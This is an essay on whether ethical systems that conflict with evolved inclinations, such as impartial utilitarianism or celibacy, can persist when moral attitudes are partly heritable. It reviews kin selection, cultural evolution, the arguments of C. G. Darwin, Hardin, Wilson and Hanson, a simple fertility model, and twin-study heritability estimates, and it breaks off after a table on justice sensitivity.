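# Can ethical systems that go beyond human nature persist if moral attitudes are partly heritable?

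## What does it mean for an ethics to go beyond human nature?

An ethical system is a body of claims about how people ought to live. Much of what such systems require comes easily. Most parents, for example, feed their children without needing a rule. Other requirements are harder to follow. Utilitarianism, the view that people should make the lives of humans and other sentient beings go as well as possible, gives a stranger's child the same weight as one's own. Monastic traditions require monks and nuns to have no children. Whether such demands can last over many generations depends partly on inheritance, because moral attitudes are partly heritable (some of the differences between people's attitudes are associated with genetic differences) and people who live by the hardest rules may leave few descendants to hold the same views.

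An ethics beyond human nature is an ethical system whose central demands conflict with inclinations that are widespread in humans and have an evolved basis. A demand is central if the system would become a different one without it, as utilitarianism would without equal concern for strangers. Nearly every moral code contains some rule that most people would not follow if they simply did what they felt like doing, such as paying a debt that the lender has forgotten, but ordinary morality would still be recognisable without that rule.

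### Human nature as a set of tendencies

Philosophers of biology tend to distrust the phrase "human nature". David Hull argued in *On Human Nature* (1986) that variation is essential to any species that evolves by natural selection, so no fixed list of traits is likely to be true of every human. Some people, for example, have no legs or no capacity for language, but they are still human. If a fixed list did hold for everyone today, that would be largely an accident, and an ethics based on it would rest on "historical happenstance".

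The philosopher Edouard Machery defends a weaker definition of human nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, Machery defines it as the traits that are common among humans and have an evolutionary explanation. This definition allows exceptions, and it allows human nature to change. Dark skin stopped being part of it some 7,000 years ago, if that is when human skin colour began to vary. Critics object that Machery has to separate what evolution explains from what social learning explains, when learning plays a part in nearly everything humans come to do. The objection has force, but we can ask whether an ethics would persist without fully separating the two. The question requires only tendencies that most people have, that evolution helped to shape, and that are stronger in some people than in others, since selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary.

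Moral philosophers also use "natural" in a sense that has no bearing on this question. G. E. Moore held in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that goodness is a non-natural property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* explains that, in the usual sense of the term, this means goodness is not identical with or reducible to any natural property, such as pleasantness. Moore's thesis is about what kind of property goodness is, and it doesn't settle how hard a moral rule is to follow. A utilitarian who equates the good with pleasure is a naturalist by Moore's standard, yet still asks people to count strangers' interests equally with their children's. Someone who agrees with Moore about goodness could also hold that a good person looks after family first.

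### Kin, partners and groups

Partiality, the tendency to care more about some people than about others, is the clearest case of an evolved inclination that an ethics may oppose. It would evolve through natural selection, which happens when individuals differ in a trait, the trait affects how many offspring they leave, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in it. Versions of the trait that lead to more offspring then become more common.

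Natural selection seems to leave no room for altruism. Biologists call an animal's behavior altruistic if it lowers the animal's own expected number of offspring and raises that of others, whatever the motive. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call warns the group but draws the predator's attention to itself. Monkeys that keep quiet hear the warnings and run less risk, so callers should become rarer.

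William Hamilton solved a large part of the puzzle in 1964. Relatives share genes, so an animal that helps a relative may be helping a copy of the very gene that disposes it to help. Hamilton showed that such a gene can spread when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipient, both in expected offspring, and r is their relatedness: the probability that the two carry copies of the same ancestral gene at a given place in the genome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives r as 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, 1/4 for grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 for full cousins. Suppose that an act of help costs the helper one expected child. It has to bring a sibling more than two, or a cousin more than eight, before a gene for it can spread. With a stranger r is close to zero, and no realistic benefit is large enough.

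Hamilton's rule does not imply that animals calculate relatedness or even recognise their kin. If relatives live close together, an animal that helps its neighbours will mostly help relatives. The rule also does not imply that genes fix behaviour. A "gene for altruism" is shorthand for a gene that makes altruistic behaviour somewhat more likely.

Unrelated individuals can also gain by helping each other. Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that helping can benefit the helper when the recipient is likely to return the help, which gives a reason to be selective about whom one helps. Competition between groups may also have led people to favour their own group. Darwin observed in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that a man ready to die for his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature", but that a tribe with many such men would defeat most others. Free-riders are a problem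 for this explanation because they accept help, give none, and out-reproduce the helpers inside every group. Biologists still argue over how much selection between groups has mattered, and over whether its modern versions differ from kin selection in substance or only in how they count the effects on reproduction.

Under kin selection and its rivals alike, altruism can evolve only if its benefits go to other altruists more often than they would by chance. In a simple model, organisms meet in pairs and pass their type on perfectly to their offspring. Two altruists get 11 units of fitness each, and two selfish organisms get 5 each. When an altruist meets a selfish organism, the altruist gets 0 and the selfish one gets 20. If pairs form at random and p is the share of altruists, altruists average 11p, while selfish organisms average 5(1 − p) + 20p, or 5 + 15p. The selfish average is higher for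 every p, so the altruists disappear. If altruists meet only altruists, they get 11 each while selfish organisms get 5, so the altruists take over. Kinship is the most common way for benefits to go disproportionately to other altruists. Equal concern for everyone removes this condition because it does not favor altruists over anyone else.

Some concern for strangers may still have evolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* gives the example of someone who sends UNICEF a cheque for children in Darfur, which does nothing to spread the giver's genes. But if human ancestors had little friendly contact with outsiders, indiscriminate sympathy would mostly have reached kin and partners, and may have been less of a burden than a more selective kind. The cheque would then be a "misfiring" of an old adaptation, like the taste for fatty food. This is largely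 speculation, as is much else in the field, because a model of how a disposition could have evolved is not evidence that it did evolve that way.

### How partial people are

The evidence on living people is firmer. Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Going That Extra Mile*, found that people travel further to see close kin than distant kin. Such findings fit Hamilton's rule but don't prove it. Allen-Arave and colleagues, cited in *Family ties* (2018), note that kin selection depends on costs and needs as well as relatedness, so a bias toward kin could have other causes. The psychologists Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, review evidence that favouritism toward one's own group appears early in childhood, that other primates share it, and that it arises even when experimenters group people by something as trivial as colour preference. They consider it partly innate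 but also open to cultural influence.

The clearest evidence of how much people differ comes from a survey of about 64,000 respondents in 60 countries. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) asked them to divide a hypothetical $1,000 between two other people. In most of the questions, one recipient was close to the respondent (a relative, a friend, a neighbour, someone of the same religion or ethnic background) and the other was a random stranger from the same country. Another question paired a compatriot with a stranger from anywhere in the world. On average, respondents gave 37 percent of the money to the more distant person, and in 55 of the 60 countries they favoured family most strongly. Yet about 27 percent of respondents split the money equally, and only 6 percent always gave everything to the closer person. Country averages ranged from around 26 percent in China, India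 and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia, but country accounted for only 8.4 percent of the variation between individuals. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error, but much of it is probably real.

A random half of the respondents had to say which division of the money they thought morally right, instead of how they would divide it. This lowered the closer person's share by only 0.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 63.4 percent. Many people, then, regard partiality as correct and not as a weakness, so an ethics of equal concern has to overcome a moral conviction as well as an inclination. The choices also cost the respondents nothing. In the United States, answers to such questions do correlate with choices about real money, but dividing a windfall between two other people is much less demanding than giving up one's own savings.

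### Three kinds of demand

A demanding ethics may require people to act against a common inclination, to give strangers equal weight, or to live in a way that leaves them with fewer children than others. None of these requirements implies the others, but they are easy to confuse because some people, such as a monk who gives everything away to the poor, meet all three.

A norm can go against inclination, give strangers equal weight, or lower the number of children its followers have, without doing the other two. A religious fast goes against inclination because people get hungry, but it requires nothing on behalf of strangers, and those who fast can have as many children as anyone else. Giving strangers equal weight need not go against inclination. Half of all the decisions that Cappelen and colleagues recorded were equal splits, so doing this was ordinary in that setting, and it left nobody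 with fewer children. A couple who stop at two children so that they can pay for good schools are doing what they want and favouring their own family. If their neighbours have four, the couple are still living by a norm whose followers have fewer children, on average, than other people do.

Caviola and Greene observe that few people donate a kidney to a stranger, give away everything they do not need, or become vegan to avoid harming animals. All of these go against common inclinations, but they can be hard to classify because they do not necessarily reduce how many children people have. A 55-year-old kidney donor with grown children loses no descendants by donating, whereas a young couple who give away the price of a larger home may well put off a second child. Natural selection depends on how many descendants people have and how closely those descendants resemble them, not on discomfort.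 It can therefore work against a comfortable norm in every generation and may not work against a very unpleasant one, although people may still abandon a norm because it is unpleasant.

### How norms pass from person to person

Cultural evolution is change over time in what people learn from one another. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two of the theory's founders, define culture as information that affects behaviour and that individuals acquire from other members of their species through teaching, imitation and other social learning. Moral rules fit that definition. They can also fit Darwin's scheme, because natural selection requires only that offspring resemble their parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) stresses that the reason for the resemblance makes no difference. A daughter who keeps a fast because her parents taught her to resembles them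 just as much as one who inherited a devout temperament. Vertical transmission is the passing of a trait from parents to children, whether by genes or by upbringing. If a norm spread only this way, its future would depend on how many children its followers had and how many of those children kept to it.

Human genes pass only from parent to child, but people can also learn norms from others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes oblique transmission, in which people learn from members of the previous generation other than their parents, from horizontal transmission, in which they learn from peers. Non-parental transmission covers both, including what people learn from leaders and media. Horizontal transmission produces faster change than vertical transmission, from parent to child, because a norm can spread without waiting for a new generation. A childless teacher with two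 hundred pupils may pass on moral norms to more people than any parent in the district. Learners tend to copy prestigious people and conform to the majority. Conformity helps a demanding norm persist in a community where most people already hold it, but works against it where few do.

Norms resemble genes only in some ways. Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin argued in 1999 that culture contains nothing analogous to biological reproduction and natural selection, and that the analogy leaves out the power relations and particular histories that explain cultural change. People do choose ideas, rework them, and later drop them, unlike their genes. Most researchers in the field respond by tracking how common a belief or practice is at one time and asking what makes it more or less common afterwards, without assuming that ideas copy themselves as genes do. This is enough to study whether an ethics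 lasts, provided one specifies what to count.

### What counts as persisting

In the weakest sense, an ethics persists if some people still hold it. For example, an order of two thousand celibates in a country of fifty million would need fifty recruits a year if each member stayed for forty years. That is perhaps one in every twelve thousand people who reach adulthood. The order could continue this way for centuries even though its members have no children.

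It is much harder for such an ethics to persist among a large share of the population, because a majority cannot draw on other people's children the way a small group can. If half of all adults were celibate, the other half would need more than four children per couple to keep the population steady, and the order would have to win over half of each new generation.

Persistence can also mean that an ethic's content stays the same, which head counts do not measure. Suppose a movement begins by asking its members for equal concern for every stranger on earth, and two centuries later asks only for a modest yearly donation. It may have kept its name, its founding texts and the descendants of its early members, and may even have grown because the rule became easier. The two thousand celibates might still follow their original rule in full, with no prospect of growing to three thousand.

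## Why might such an ethics be expected to die out?

Early versions of the argument that such an ethics will die out were about birth control. The rule "have a small family" is the clearest example of a norm whose followers have fewer children, on average, than other people do. Later writers extended the argument to conscience in general, to equal concern for strangers, and eventually to any value that does not serve reproduction.

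### Birth control and the wish for children

Charles Galton Darwin, a physicist and a grandson of the naturalist, stated the argument clearly in *Comments on General Osborn's Address* (1953), written for the *Eugenics Review* in reply to Frederick Osborn. Osborn had told the Planned Parenthood Federation that populations would regulate themselves if everyone planned their own family.

Darwin argued that natural selection gave the higher animals a strong sexual instinct and a strong instinct to care for their young. These were enough to keep a species going, even if few animals had a separate wish for offspring. Contraception breaks the link between sex and births, so the number of children people have now depends much more on how many they want. Some people want children more than others do. If those people have more children, and the children inherit the wish, it will become more common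 in each generation. Darwin feared that the wish might eventually grow as intense as the sexual instinct, though he thought a much smaller change would be enough to maintain the population. The process would be painless, and almost nobody would notice it.

He expected this to take thousands of years, and called the argument "thermodynamic" because it rested on general principle rather than experience. He said the argument would fail if contraception turned out not to limit families, as seemed to be the case in the United States at the time. Birth rates have since dropped below replacement (the level that keeps a population steady) in many countries, so the assumption that contraception limits families is more plausible now than it was in 1953.

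The same article describes a cultural version that needs no genetic change. Darwin predicted that a cheap contraceptive pill would greatly strengthen any religion that forbade it, because the faithful would have the largest families and "most children adopt their parents' creed". He answered the objection that children from small families get a better upbringing by arguing that most children of large families survive too in prosperous times, and that their greater numbers would give them the advantage in times of disorder. His prediction depends on how many children stay in their parents' religion, but he gave no figures for this.

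Darwin's forecasts for the nearer future were less accurate. Time's *Million-Year Prophecy* summarised his book *The Next Million Years* as predicting that humans would keep multiplying, whatever governments and religions did, until starvation stopped them. Instead, family sizes fell across most of the world. Seventy years is too short to test a prediction about thousands of years, but in that time culture greatly reduced family size, and selection did not visibly reverse the change.

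### Conscience and the commons

The ecologist Garrett Hardin took up Darwin's argument in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). The essay is best known for its example of a shared pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the proceeds but bears only a fraction of the loss from overgrazing, so every herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought parents in a welfare state were in a similar position, and asked whether appeals to conscience could keep their families small.

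Charles Galton Darwin thought that appeals to people to have fewer children would fail in the long run. People differ in how strongly they respond to such appeals, and those who ignore them have more children. If responsiveness is partly heritable, each generation will be a little less responsive than the last. Hardin quoted a later paper by Darwin, *Can Man Control His Numbers?* (1960), in which *Homo progenitivus* replaces *Homo contracipiens*, the variety of human that limits its births, possibly after hundreds of generations.

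Hardin added that conscience has to be hereditary "only in the most general formal sense". He wrote that the result would be the same whether parents passed it on through their germ cells or "exosomatically" (outside the body, as in upbringing). If someone denied both possibilities, he asked, what would be the point of education?

But education is a poor example for Hardin's purpose, because teachers mostly teach other people's children. His conclusion follows for attitudes that pass from parent to child, but he gave no reason to think that conscience passes only that way.

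He also claimed that the argument "applies equally well" whenever society asks people to restrain themselves for the general good. That claim requires another premise, that people who restrain themselves have fewer children than those who don't. If an appeal to have fewer children works on anyone, those who ignore it will have more children than those who heed it. But a fisherman who respects a voluntary catch limit earns less money, and whether he also has fewer children depends on how income affects family size where he lives. For most norms that go against inclination, it has to be shown that people who follow them have fewer children.

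Hardin thought restraint was possible, but only through coercion that a majority had agreed to, as with taxes. He notoriously wanted to apply such coercion to family size. His policy does not follow from the selection argument alone, since one could accept the argument and still think that the freedom to have children matters more.

### Equal concern for strangers

In *Discriminating Altruisms* (1982), Hardin applied the same reasoning to impartial ethics. He defined "universalism" as altruism that does not discriminate by kinship, acquaintance, shared values, or nearness in time or space, and argued that it could not last.

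He began with a thought experiment in which God creates a species of pure altruists. Sooner or later a mutation produces an individual who is somewhat less altruistic. This individual benefits from the others' help while giving less, so it leaves more offspring, and its descendants become typical of the species. The same happens to altruists in the random-pairing model described earlier.

Hardin then considered altruism within groups of increasing size, from the family through long-standing associates and the tribe to the nation. Families whose members help each other do better than people who stand alone, and tribes whose members are loyal do better than tribes that fall apart. In each case, success against rivals makes up for members' sacrifices. A group that includes all of humanity has no rivals, so nothing makes up for the sacrifices. The only exception Hardin could think of was competition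 from Mars or some other world. He was arguing against the philosopher Peter Singer, who held in *The Expanding Circle* that concern for everyone was both praiseworthy and possible.

He again insisted that the argument did not require genetic differences. Suppose that parents exchanged all their children at random, so that foster parents raised everyone. If loyalty to one's family gave an advantage, households that taught it would still do better than those that did not, and that loyalty would persist through culture alone.

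The point about rivals applies to a world in which everyone is a universalist. Real universalists live among people who disagree with them, and their organisations compete with others for members, money and influence. Hardin observed that universalists, like the supporters of every cause, rely on close-knit groups of friends. People who give to distant strangers may be very loyal to one another, and if their group prospers, its beliefs may spread. Hardin also granted that a broader altruism does not necessarily eliminate narrower ones, because social life contains many small environments that favour different behaviour. By the same reasoning, narrower loyalties might leave room for some universalists. His argument gives fairly good reason to doubt that nearly everyone will come to practise equal concern, but much weaker reason to expect the ideal to disappear.

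### Culture on a leash

The biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote in *On Human Nature* (1978) that "the genes hold culture on a leash". He thought the leash was very long, but that values would inevitably be "constrained in accordance with their effects on the human gene pool". In the lecture *Comparative Social Theory* (1979), he asked whether cultural evolution could gain its own momentum and lose all connection with biology. "The answer must be no", he said, and gave as examples innovations that lead to self-destruction and celibacy.

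The metaphor covers two mechanisms. The first, which Darwin and Hardin had already described, is that people who take up a norm such as celibacy leave few or no children. The second concerns what people find easy to learn. Wilson thought that humans inherit a set of predispositions, which he called a "biogram", that make some values easier to acquire than others. He imagined a civilisation of intelligent termites whose philosophers find it self-evident that darkness is good, that workers must not reproduce, and that the sick should give up their bodies as food. Humans could memorise such an ethics, but few would feel that it was right.

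According to Wilson, people value themselves most, their closest relatives almost as much, and most people in remote parts of the world "at next to nothing". He says they come to care a great deal about distant generations only after "an unusual amount of education and reflective thought". If so, an ordinary upbringing will often fail to pass on that concern. But Wilson probably exaggerated how partial people are, since respondents to Cappelen and colleagues' survey often divided the hypothetical money equally.

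He was more careful about how long genetic change would take. He estimated that, under moderate selection, one gene could largely replace another in a population in as few as ten generations, or two to three hundred years. New and complex patterns of behaviour depend on many genes and might take hundreds or thousands of generations to evolve. Selection can change the average of an existing trait faster than that, because the population already has the necessary genetic differences.

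The philosopher Holmes Rolston objects to the idea that genes hold culture on a leash in Metanexus' *Genes and the Adapted Mind*. He argues that the brain has far more connections than there are genes to specify them, and that cultures change too quickly for genes to keep up. Selection would therefore have favoured people who could learn whatever their culture had to teach. Rolston writes that nobody needs Darwin's genes to be a Darwinian or Jesus' genes to be a Christian. He accepts that humans inherit some dispositions, such as protecting their children and being suspicious of strangers, but thinks people can examine and choose to offset them.

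This is a good reply to the view that genes tightly limit which values people can learn, but a weaker reply to the point about descendants. People who could learn any value could learn celibacy, and those who did would still have no children. If some people were easier to persuade than others, partly for genetic reasons, selection would act against whatever made them easy to persuade.

### The argument in steps

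The claims of Darwin, Hardin and Wilson fit together as follows.

1. People in a population differ in whether they hold a given ethics beyond human nature.
2. Children tend to resemble their parents in this, because of genes, upbringing or both.
3. People who hold the ethics have fewer children, on average, than people who do not.
4. The ethics fits evolved feelings badly, so people learn it less readily, or abandon it more often, than an ethics that fits those feelings well.
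5. Recruitment, teaching and institutions do not make up for the losses.
6. All this remains true for many generations.

The share of people who hold the ethics will therefore fall until the ethics is rare or gone, unless it changes into something easier to live by.

Such an ethics might die out because its followers have too few descendants or because people learn it poorly. If followers have fewer children than other people and those children take after them, the ethics becomes less common even when it is pleasant to live by and easy to teach. Poor learning can also make it less common, even when its followers have large families. For example, a strict sect whose couples have eight children each will shrink if more than about six of the eight leave and nobody joins.

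These two possibilities require different evidence. To show that an ethics is declining because its adherents are leaving fewer descendants, we need figures on family size and on how closely children resemble their parents. To show that people learn it poorly, we need evidence that emotional reactions affect which norms survive, and there is some evidence of this. Neither possibility strictly requires genetic heritability. It matters because genetic differences might persist when schools, media and laws change, and because parents pass on genes whether or not they try to teach their values.

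Much depends on the fifth premise. Darwin assumed that most children take their creed from their parents, and Hardin's result requires something similar.

### The simplest model

A small model shows how quickly a difference in family size could work if the fifth premise were true. Let p be the share of adults who hold a norm. Let w be their relative fertility, which is the average number of children they have divided by the average for everyone else. Suppose that people marry within their own group and that vertical transmission is perfect, so that every child of parents who hold the norm grows up to hold it, and no other child does. For every 1 − p people without the norm in the next generation, there will be wp people with it. The new share is

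p′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

It is easier to work with the odds, p / (1 − p), which compare the number of people who hold the norm with the number who do not. One generation later,

p′ / (1 − p′) = w × p / (1 − p)

Each generation therefore multiplies the odds by w, and after t generations they are wᵗ times what they were at the start.

Suppose couples who hold the norm have 2.1 children while other couples have 3, so w = 0.7. If half the population holds the norm at first, the odds are 1. After one generation the odds fall to 0.7, a share of 41 percent. After ten generations they are 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, and the share is 2.7 percent. With generations of 25 to 30 years, this takes 250 to 300 years. The table shows the remaining share for other values of w, also starting from 50 percent.

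| Relative fertility (w) | After 5 generations | After 10 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 44% | 37% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 26% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 14% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Small differences in fertility take a long time to matter. At w = 0.95, the share needs about 90 generations, or more than two thousand years, to fall from 50 percent to 1 percent. Few societies have kept the same moral views, or the same differences in family size, for anywhere near that long.

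The model also describes the norm's share of the population, not the number of people who hold it. If couples who hold the norm have 2.8 children and other couples have 4, w is again 0.7. Early deaths aside, the number of people who hold the norm grows by 40 percent each generation while their share shrinks. Such an ethics would lose its majority but would not be in danger of dying out.

The result depends on several assumptions:

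- w stays constant.
- Retention is complete, meaning that everyone raised in the norm keeps it.
- There is no recruitment, so nobody raised outside the norm adopts it.
- Couples share the norm, both groups have their children at the same ages, and nobody migrates.

Darwin's article contains a reason to doubt that w stays constant. American families were getting larger in the early 1950s, and the increase was apparently greatest among couples who used contraception. A gap that can close or reverse within a few decades may not last for ten generations.

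Assuming that all children keep the norm makes the norm look more durable than it is, since some children always leave, while excluding recruitment makes it look less durable. For a celibate order, w is 0, so in the model its rule disappears after one generation, however many recruits a real order might attract. Models that include both recruitment and imperfect retention can give very different results.

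### Descendants who value descendants

The economist Robin Hanson draws a broader conclusion in *On Evolved Values* (2021). He writes that humans have "a big mess of opaque habits and desires" that led their ancestors to have descendants. After enough further evolution, he expects people to know, directly and abstractly, that what they value is having more descendants. In varied and changing environments, a simple general goal would help them more than a collection of old habits. Darwin had predicted a stronger instinct rather than an explicit aim of this kind. Hanson applies his prediction to artificial as well as biological descendants.

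Moral rules could still exist in such a world, but people would follow them for a different reason. If crowds punished anyone who broke a norm, selection would favour people who pleased the crowd, because this would help them reproduce. A strong world government would not change the result, because people would try to win its favour for the same purpose.

Altruism that reduces reproduction would become less common. Hanson's example is someone who builds a useful bridge or invents something, but leaves fewer descendants in the long run as a result. The act helps civilisation now but makes such acts rarer later, and he asks whether civilisation is really better off.

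One might answer that the builder's example could inspire other people. Hanson responds by asking us to suppose that someone makes the colour purple more popular, but that the traits and habits that led them to promote it are reproducing less than their rivals. He argues that as those traits and habits decline, purple will eventually stop spreading and decline too. This is true if the spread of purple depends on people with those traits and habits. But if each generation picks up the fashion from strangers, and new promoters come from families of every sort, purple can outlast the descendants of those who started it.

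Hanson allows for some exceptions. There might be a stable arrangement in which the behaviour that maximises reproduction also happens to serve other values, though he thinks it could be hard to maintain. The only alternative he sees is to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl. That would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, and he fears the civilisation would then slowly rot.

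### Cultural drift and its critics

If selection removes norms that lead people to have fewer children, it may seem odd that such norms are so common. Small families are now normal in rich countries, and lack of food is not the reason. Hanson tries to explain this in his more recent work on "cultural drift". He told the interviewer Ivan, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, that cultural evolution is humanity's great advantage and that "we broke it".

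According to Hanson, selection keeps cultures adapted to their circumstances if there are many cultures, they don't change much at random, their circumstances change slowly, and badly adapted cultures do much worse than others. He compares this to driving. A driver can follow a winding road at low speed with a clear view, but will crash if the car goes too fast or responds too slowly to the wheel.

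Hanson thinks that conditions in 1700 were good for eliminating harmful customs. Most people lived in one of several hundred thousand peasant cultures, each with about a thousand members. They tried to do things as their parents had, and the world economy had been doubling only about once every thousand years. War, famine and disease were frequent, so a village that adopted a harmful marriage custom might soon disappear, and its neighbours might absorb what was left.

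Nation-building then turned these villages into one or two hundred national cultures, and during the last century elites around the world came to share a single culture. Peace and wealth now allow badly adapted cultures to survive. The economy doubles in less than twenty years, and many of the most admired people are activists who changed their culture for reasons that had little to do with adaptation. Under these conditions, a norm that lowers fertility can spread through most of the world before anything checks it. Differences in family size still act against the norm, but take centuries to have much effect.

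Ivan objected that cultures don't have clear boundaries as species do. The finance departments of two companies, for example, may have more in common with each other than with the engineers in their own firms. Hanson agreed that the relevant scale depends on the behaviour. He is most concerned about moral and legal rules that people feel everyone must follow, since these can vary only between whole nations, or hardly at all. For example, only Iran allows payment for organs, so other countries have little chance to learn whether it works.

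The evidence for drift is fairly weak. Hanson relies mainly on analogies to argue that selection between cultures matters more than change within them. He says that fragmented habitats such as reefs and rivers have produced more of today's life than large uniform ones, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. When Ivan asked how large the difference was in nature, Hanson called it "substantial" but did not have a figure. Even if both analogies are sound, they do not show that drift caused the fall in fertility. Better contraception and paid careers for women might also have reduced family size in a world with a hundred thousand cultures.

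Hanson expects the period of low fertility to end when insular groups with large families replace everyone else. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post about a talk he gave in 2024, quotes him as saying that the Amish and Mennonites double every twenty years and would come to dominate within a few centuries. A group of half a million people that doubled every twenty years would pass eight billion after 280 years. But it would have to sustain that growth through fourteen doublings, find land and work for billions of people, and keep nearly all of its children as members. Hanson treats such a takeover as a naive projection of current trends, though he considers it more likely than any other specific scenario.

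The post then asks why this is a problem. If the Amish replace liberal societies, a better-adapted culture has replaced a worse-adapted one, which is how selection is supposed to work. Hanson says he wants people to look at culture from the outside, yet the losses he warns about, such as several centuries with little innovation and a less liberal world, are bad only by the standards of people who value innovation and liberality. Other critics say he treats adaptive values as better values. Someone who believes everyone's welfare counts equally might reasonably want to stop cultural competition if it would replace that belief with loyalty to one's own group.

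Hanson replies that people must behave adaptively to achieve any other goal they have for their distant descendants, because a lineage that doesn't soon dies out. He grants in *On Evolved Values* that people are free not to care and can be "content to achieve the values that you now have", but adds that they must then accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining fraction of future behaviour.

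This reply shows why someone with unusual values might care about adaptation, but it does not show that adaptive values are better. It also depends on the premise that values pass mainly to descendants. A utilitarian who accepted Hanson's forecast could still care equally about strangers, and might spend more time trying to persuade other people's children.

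## How heritable are moral attitudes?

Children may resemble their parents morally because they inherit their parents' genes, because they grow up in their parents' home, or both. Finding that generous parents have generous children doesn't show which explanation is right, since most parents provide both genes and upbringing. Researchers have mostly studied twins to separate the two.

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in one population at one time that is associated with genetic differences between them. A heritability of 40 percent for generosity does not mean that 40 percent of anyone's generosity comes from their genes. We also can't infer from it how generous the same people would have been in a different society.

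### The twin method

Identical twins (monozygotic, or MZ) develop from one fertilised egg and have practically the same DNA. Fraternal twins (dizygotic, or DZ) develop from two eggs and, like other full siblings, share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up in the same home at the same time. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, researchers using the classical twin method attribute the extra resemblance to genes.

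The method divides the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1: heritability (h²), shared environment (c²) and a remainder (e²). The shared environment covers influences that make siblings raised together alike, such as parental teaching. The remainder covers everything that makes identical twins differ, such as separate friends, illnesses, chance events in development and measurement error.

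A correlation, r, expresses how closely twins resemble each other, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for a perfect match. Identical twins have all their genes and their home in common, so rMZ = h² + c². Fraternal twins have the home and half the genes in common, so rDZ = ½h² + c². Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the shared environment and leaves half the heritability. The three shares are therefore

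h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

c² = 2rDZ − rMZ

e² = 1 − rMZ

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.5 on a questionnaire about helping strangers, and fraternal twins at 0.3. Doubling the difference of 0.2 gives a heritability of 40 percent. The shared environment accounts for 10 percent of the variation in scores, which is twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical correlation (0.6 − 0.5). Everything else accounts for the remaining 50 percent.

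Doubling the difference also doubles any error in it. With 300 pairs of each kind, the 95 percent confidence interval around that 40 percent estimate would be about 13 to 67 percent. If the correlation for fraternal twins is less than half that for identical twins, the formulas give a negative c², which is impossible.

For this reason, researchers usually fit statistical models that keep every share at zero or above. They often drop the shared environment if a model without it fits the data about as well. This doesn't show that the shared environment has no effect, because a study of a few hundred pairs may not detect one that accounts for 10 percent of the variation.

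### Impartial beneficence

The twin study most relevant to equal concern for strangers used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) developed this questionnaire in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* because earlier research had relied on dilemmas about killing one person to save several. Psychopaths tend to give the "utilitarian" answer to such dilemmas, although they typically care little about other people's welfare.

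The scale therefore measures two attitudes separately. Impartial beneficence is the view that we should care equally about everyone's well-being, however distant they are, even if this requires considerable self-sacrifice. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm innocent people when this produces more good overall. People who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to show more empathic concern, identification with all of humanity, and concern for future generations. People who scored high on instrumental harm tended to show less of all three.

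*Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that the psychologist Timothy Bates gave the scale to twins from the Brisbane Adolescent Twin Study in Australia. He estimated heritability at 58 percent for impartial beneficence, 42 percent for instrumental harm, and 52 percent for utilitarian inclination overall. The shared environment made little difference to any of them.

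The precision of these figures depends on the number of twin pairs. Kara-Yakoubian reports a sample of 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins. If these are individuals, they make at most 219 identical and 313 fraternal pairs. By the simple formulas, and assuming no shared environment, a heritability of 58 percent would then have a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way, or about 19 if the figures count pairs. A model that leaves out the shared environment gives a narrower range, but that range is valid only if the shared environment has no effect. The gap between 58 and 42 percent may therefore be due to chance, but the true heritability of impartial beneficence in this population is unlikely to be close to zero.

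Bates also found that the genetic influences on impartial concern and on support for sacrificing the few for the many were largely separate, so people do not appear to inherit utilitarianism as a whole. Kahane and colleagues found that the two attitudes were independent in the general population but closely associated among moral philosophers, perhaps because philosophers see both as consequences of a single principle. Even a person born with an unusually impartial temperament would probably have to learn the rest of the theory from someone.

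High scores also don't show that people live by the ethics. Kahane and colleagues designed the scale to measure leanings that resemble utilitarianism to some degree, since few if any people outside philosophy are full utilitarians. They note that the median donation to charity in the United Kingdom was £168 a year, while a tenth of the median salary was about £2,700. Scores on the scale can't show whether willingness to give away a tenth of one's income is as heritable as agreement with statements about impartiality.

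### Justice and altruism

Heritability estimates depend heavily on how researchers define the trait, as a study of Norwegian twins shows. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* (Eftedal, Kleppestø and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 312 identical and 298 fraternal same-sex pairs born between 1945 and 1960. The questionnaire measured how strongly people react to injustice as its victim, as an observer, as someone who benefits from it, and as the person who commits it, with two questions for each role. The table gives the reported twin correlations and the shares calculated from them with the simple formulas.

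| Role | rMZ | rDZ | h² | c² | e² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.65 |
| Observer | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.71 |
| Beneficiary | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Perpetrator | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.74 |

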